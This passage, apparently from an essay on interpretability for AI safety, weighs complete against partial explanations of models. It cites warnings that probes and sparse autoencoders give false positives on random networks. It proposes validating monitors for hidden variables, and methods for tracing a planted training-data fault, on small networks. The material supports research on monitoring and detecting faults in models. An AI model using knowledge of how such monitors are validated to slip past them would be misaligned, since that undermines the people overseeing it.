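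Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey interpretability for safety in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations. They question whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation as a risk. The best argument for continuing to seek complete explanations is that a partial one may leave out the mechanism behind a rare failure. But companies already need to investigate and monitor models that nobody can fully explain, which is the best argument against waiting for complete explanations.

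### What small networks can test

Small networks are the place to find out whether complete explanations are possible. Because the right answers are known, a researcher can check whether an explanation also predicts the network's mistakes. Failing to explain a small network would also be informative, since more computing power would not obviously fix the problem.

Nearer-term safety work needs tools that avoid false positives. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. (The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The probe that read nesting depth from an untrained Pythia-1B is a similar case. Anyone developing a monitor for a hidden variable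 could first train small networks that use the variable, store it without using it, or do neither, then check whether the monitor can tell them apart.

Researchers can also use small networks to test methods for tracing behaviour back to its cause. They can add a known fault to the training data, such as bracket strings with one kind of error labelled as valid, and check whether the method finds it. They can then retrain the network 30 times with and without the fault, which would take far too much compute for a large model. Passing such tests would not show that a method works on a large model, where many subprograms may share the same activations. But researchers should not trust a method on large models if it misses known faults in small ones.
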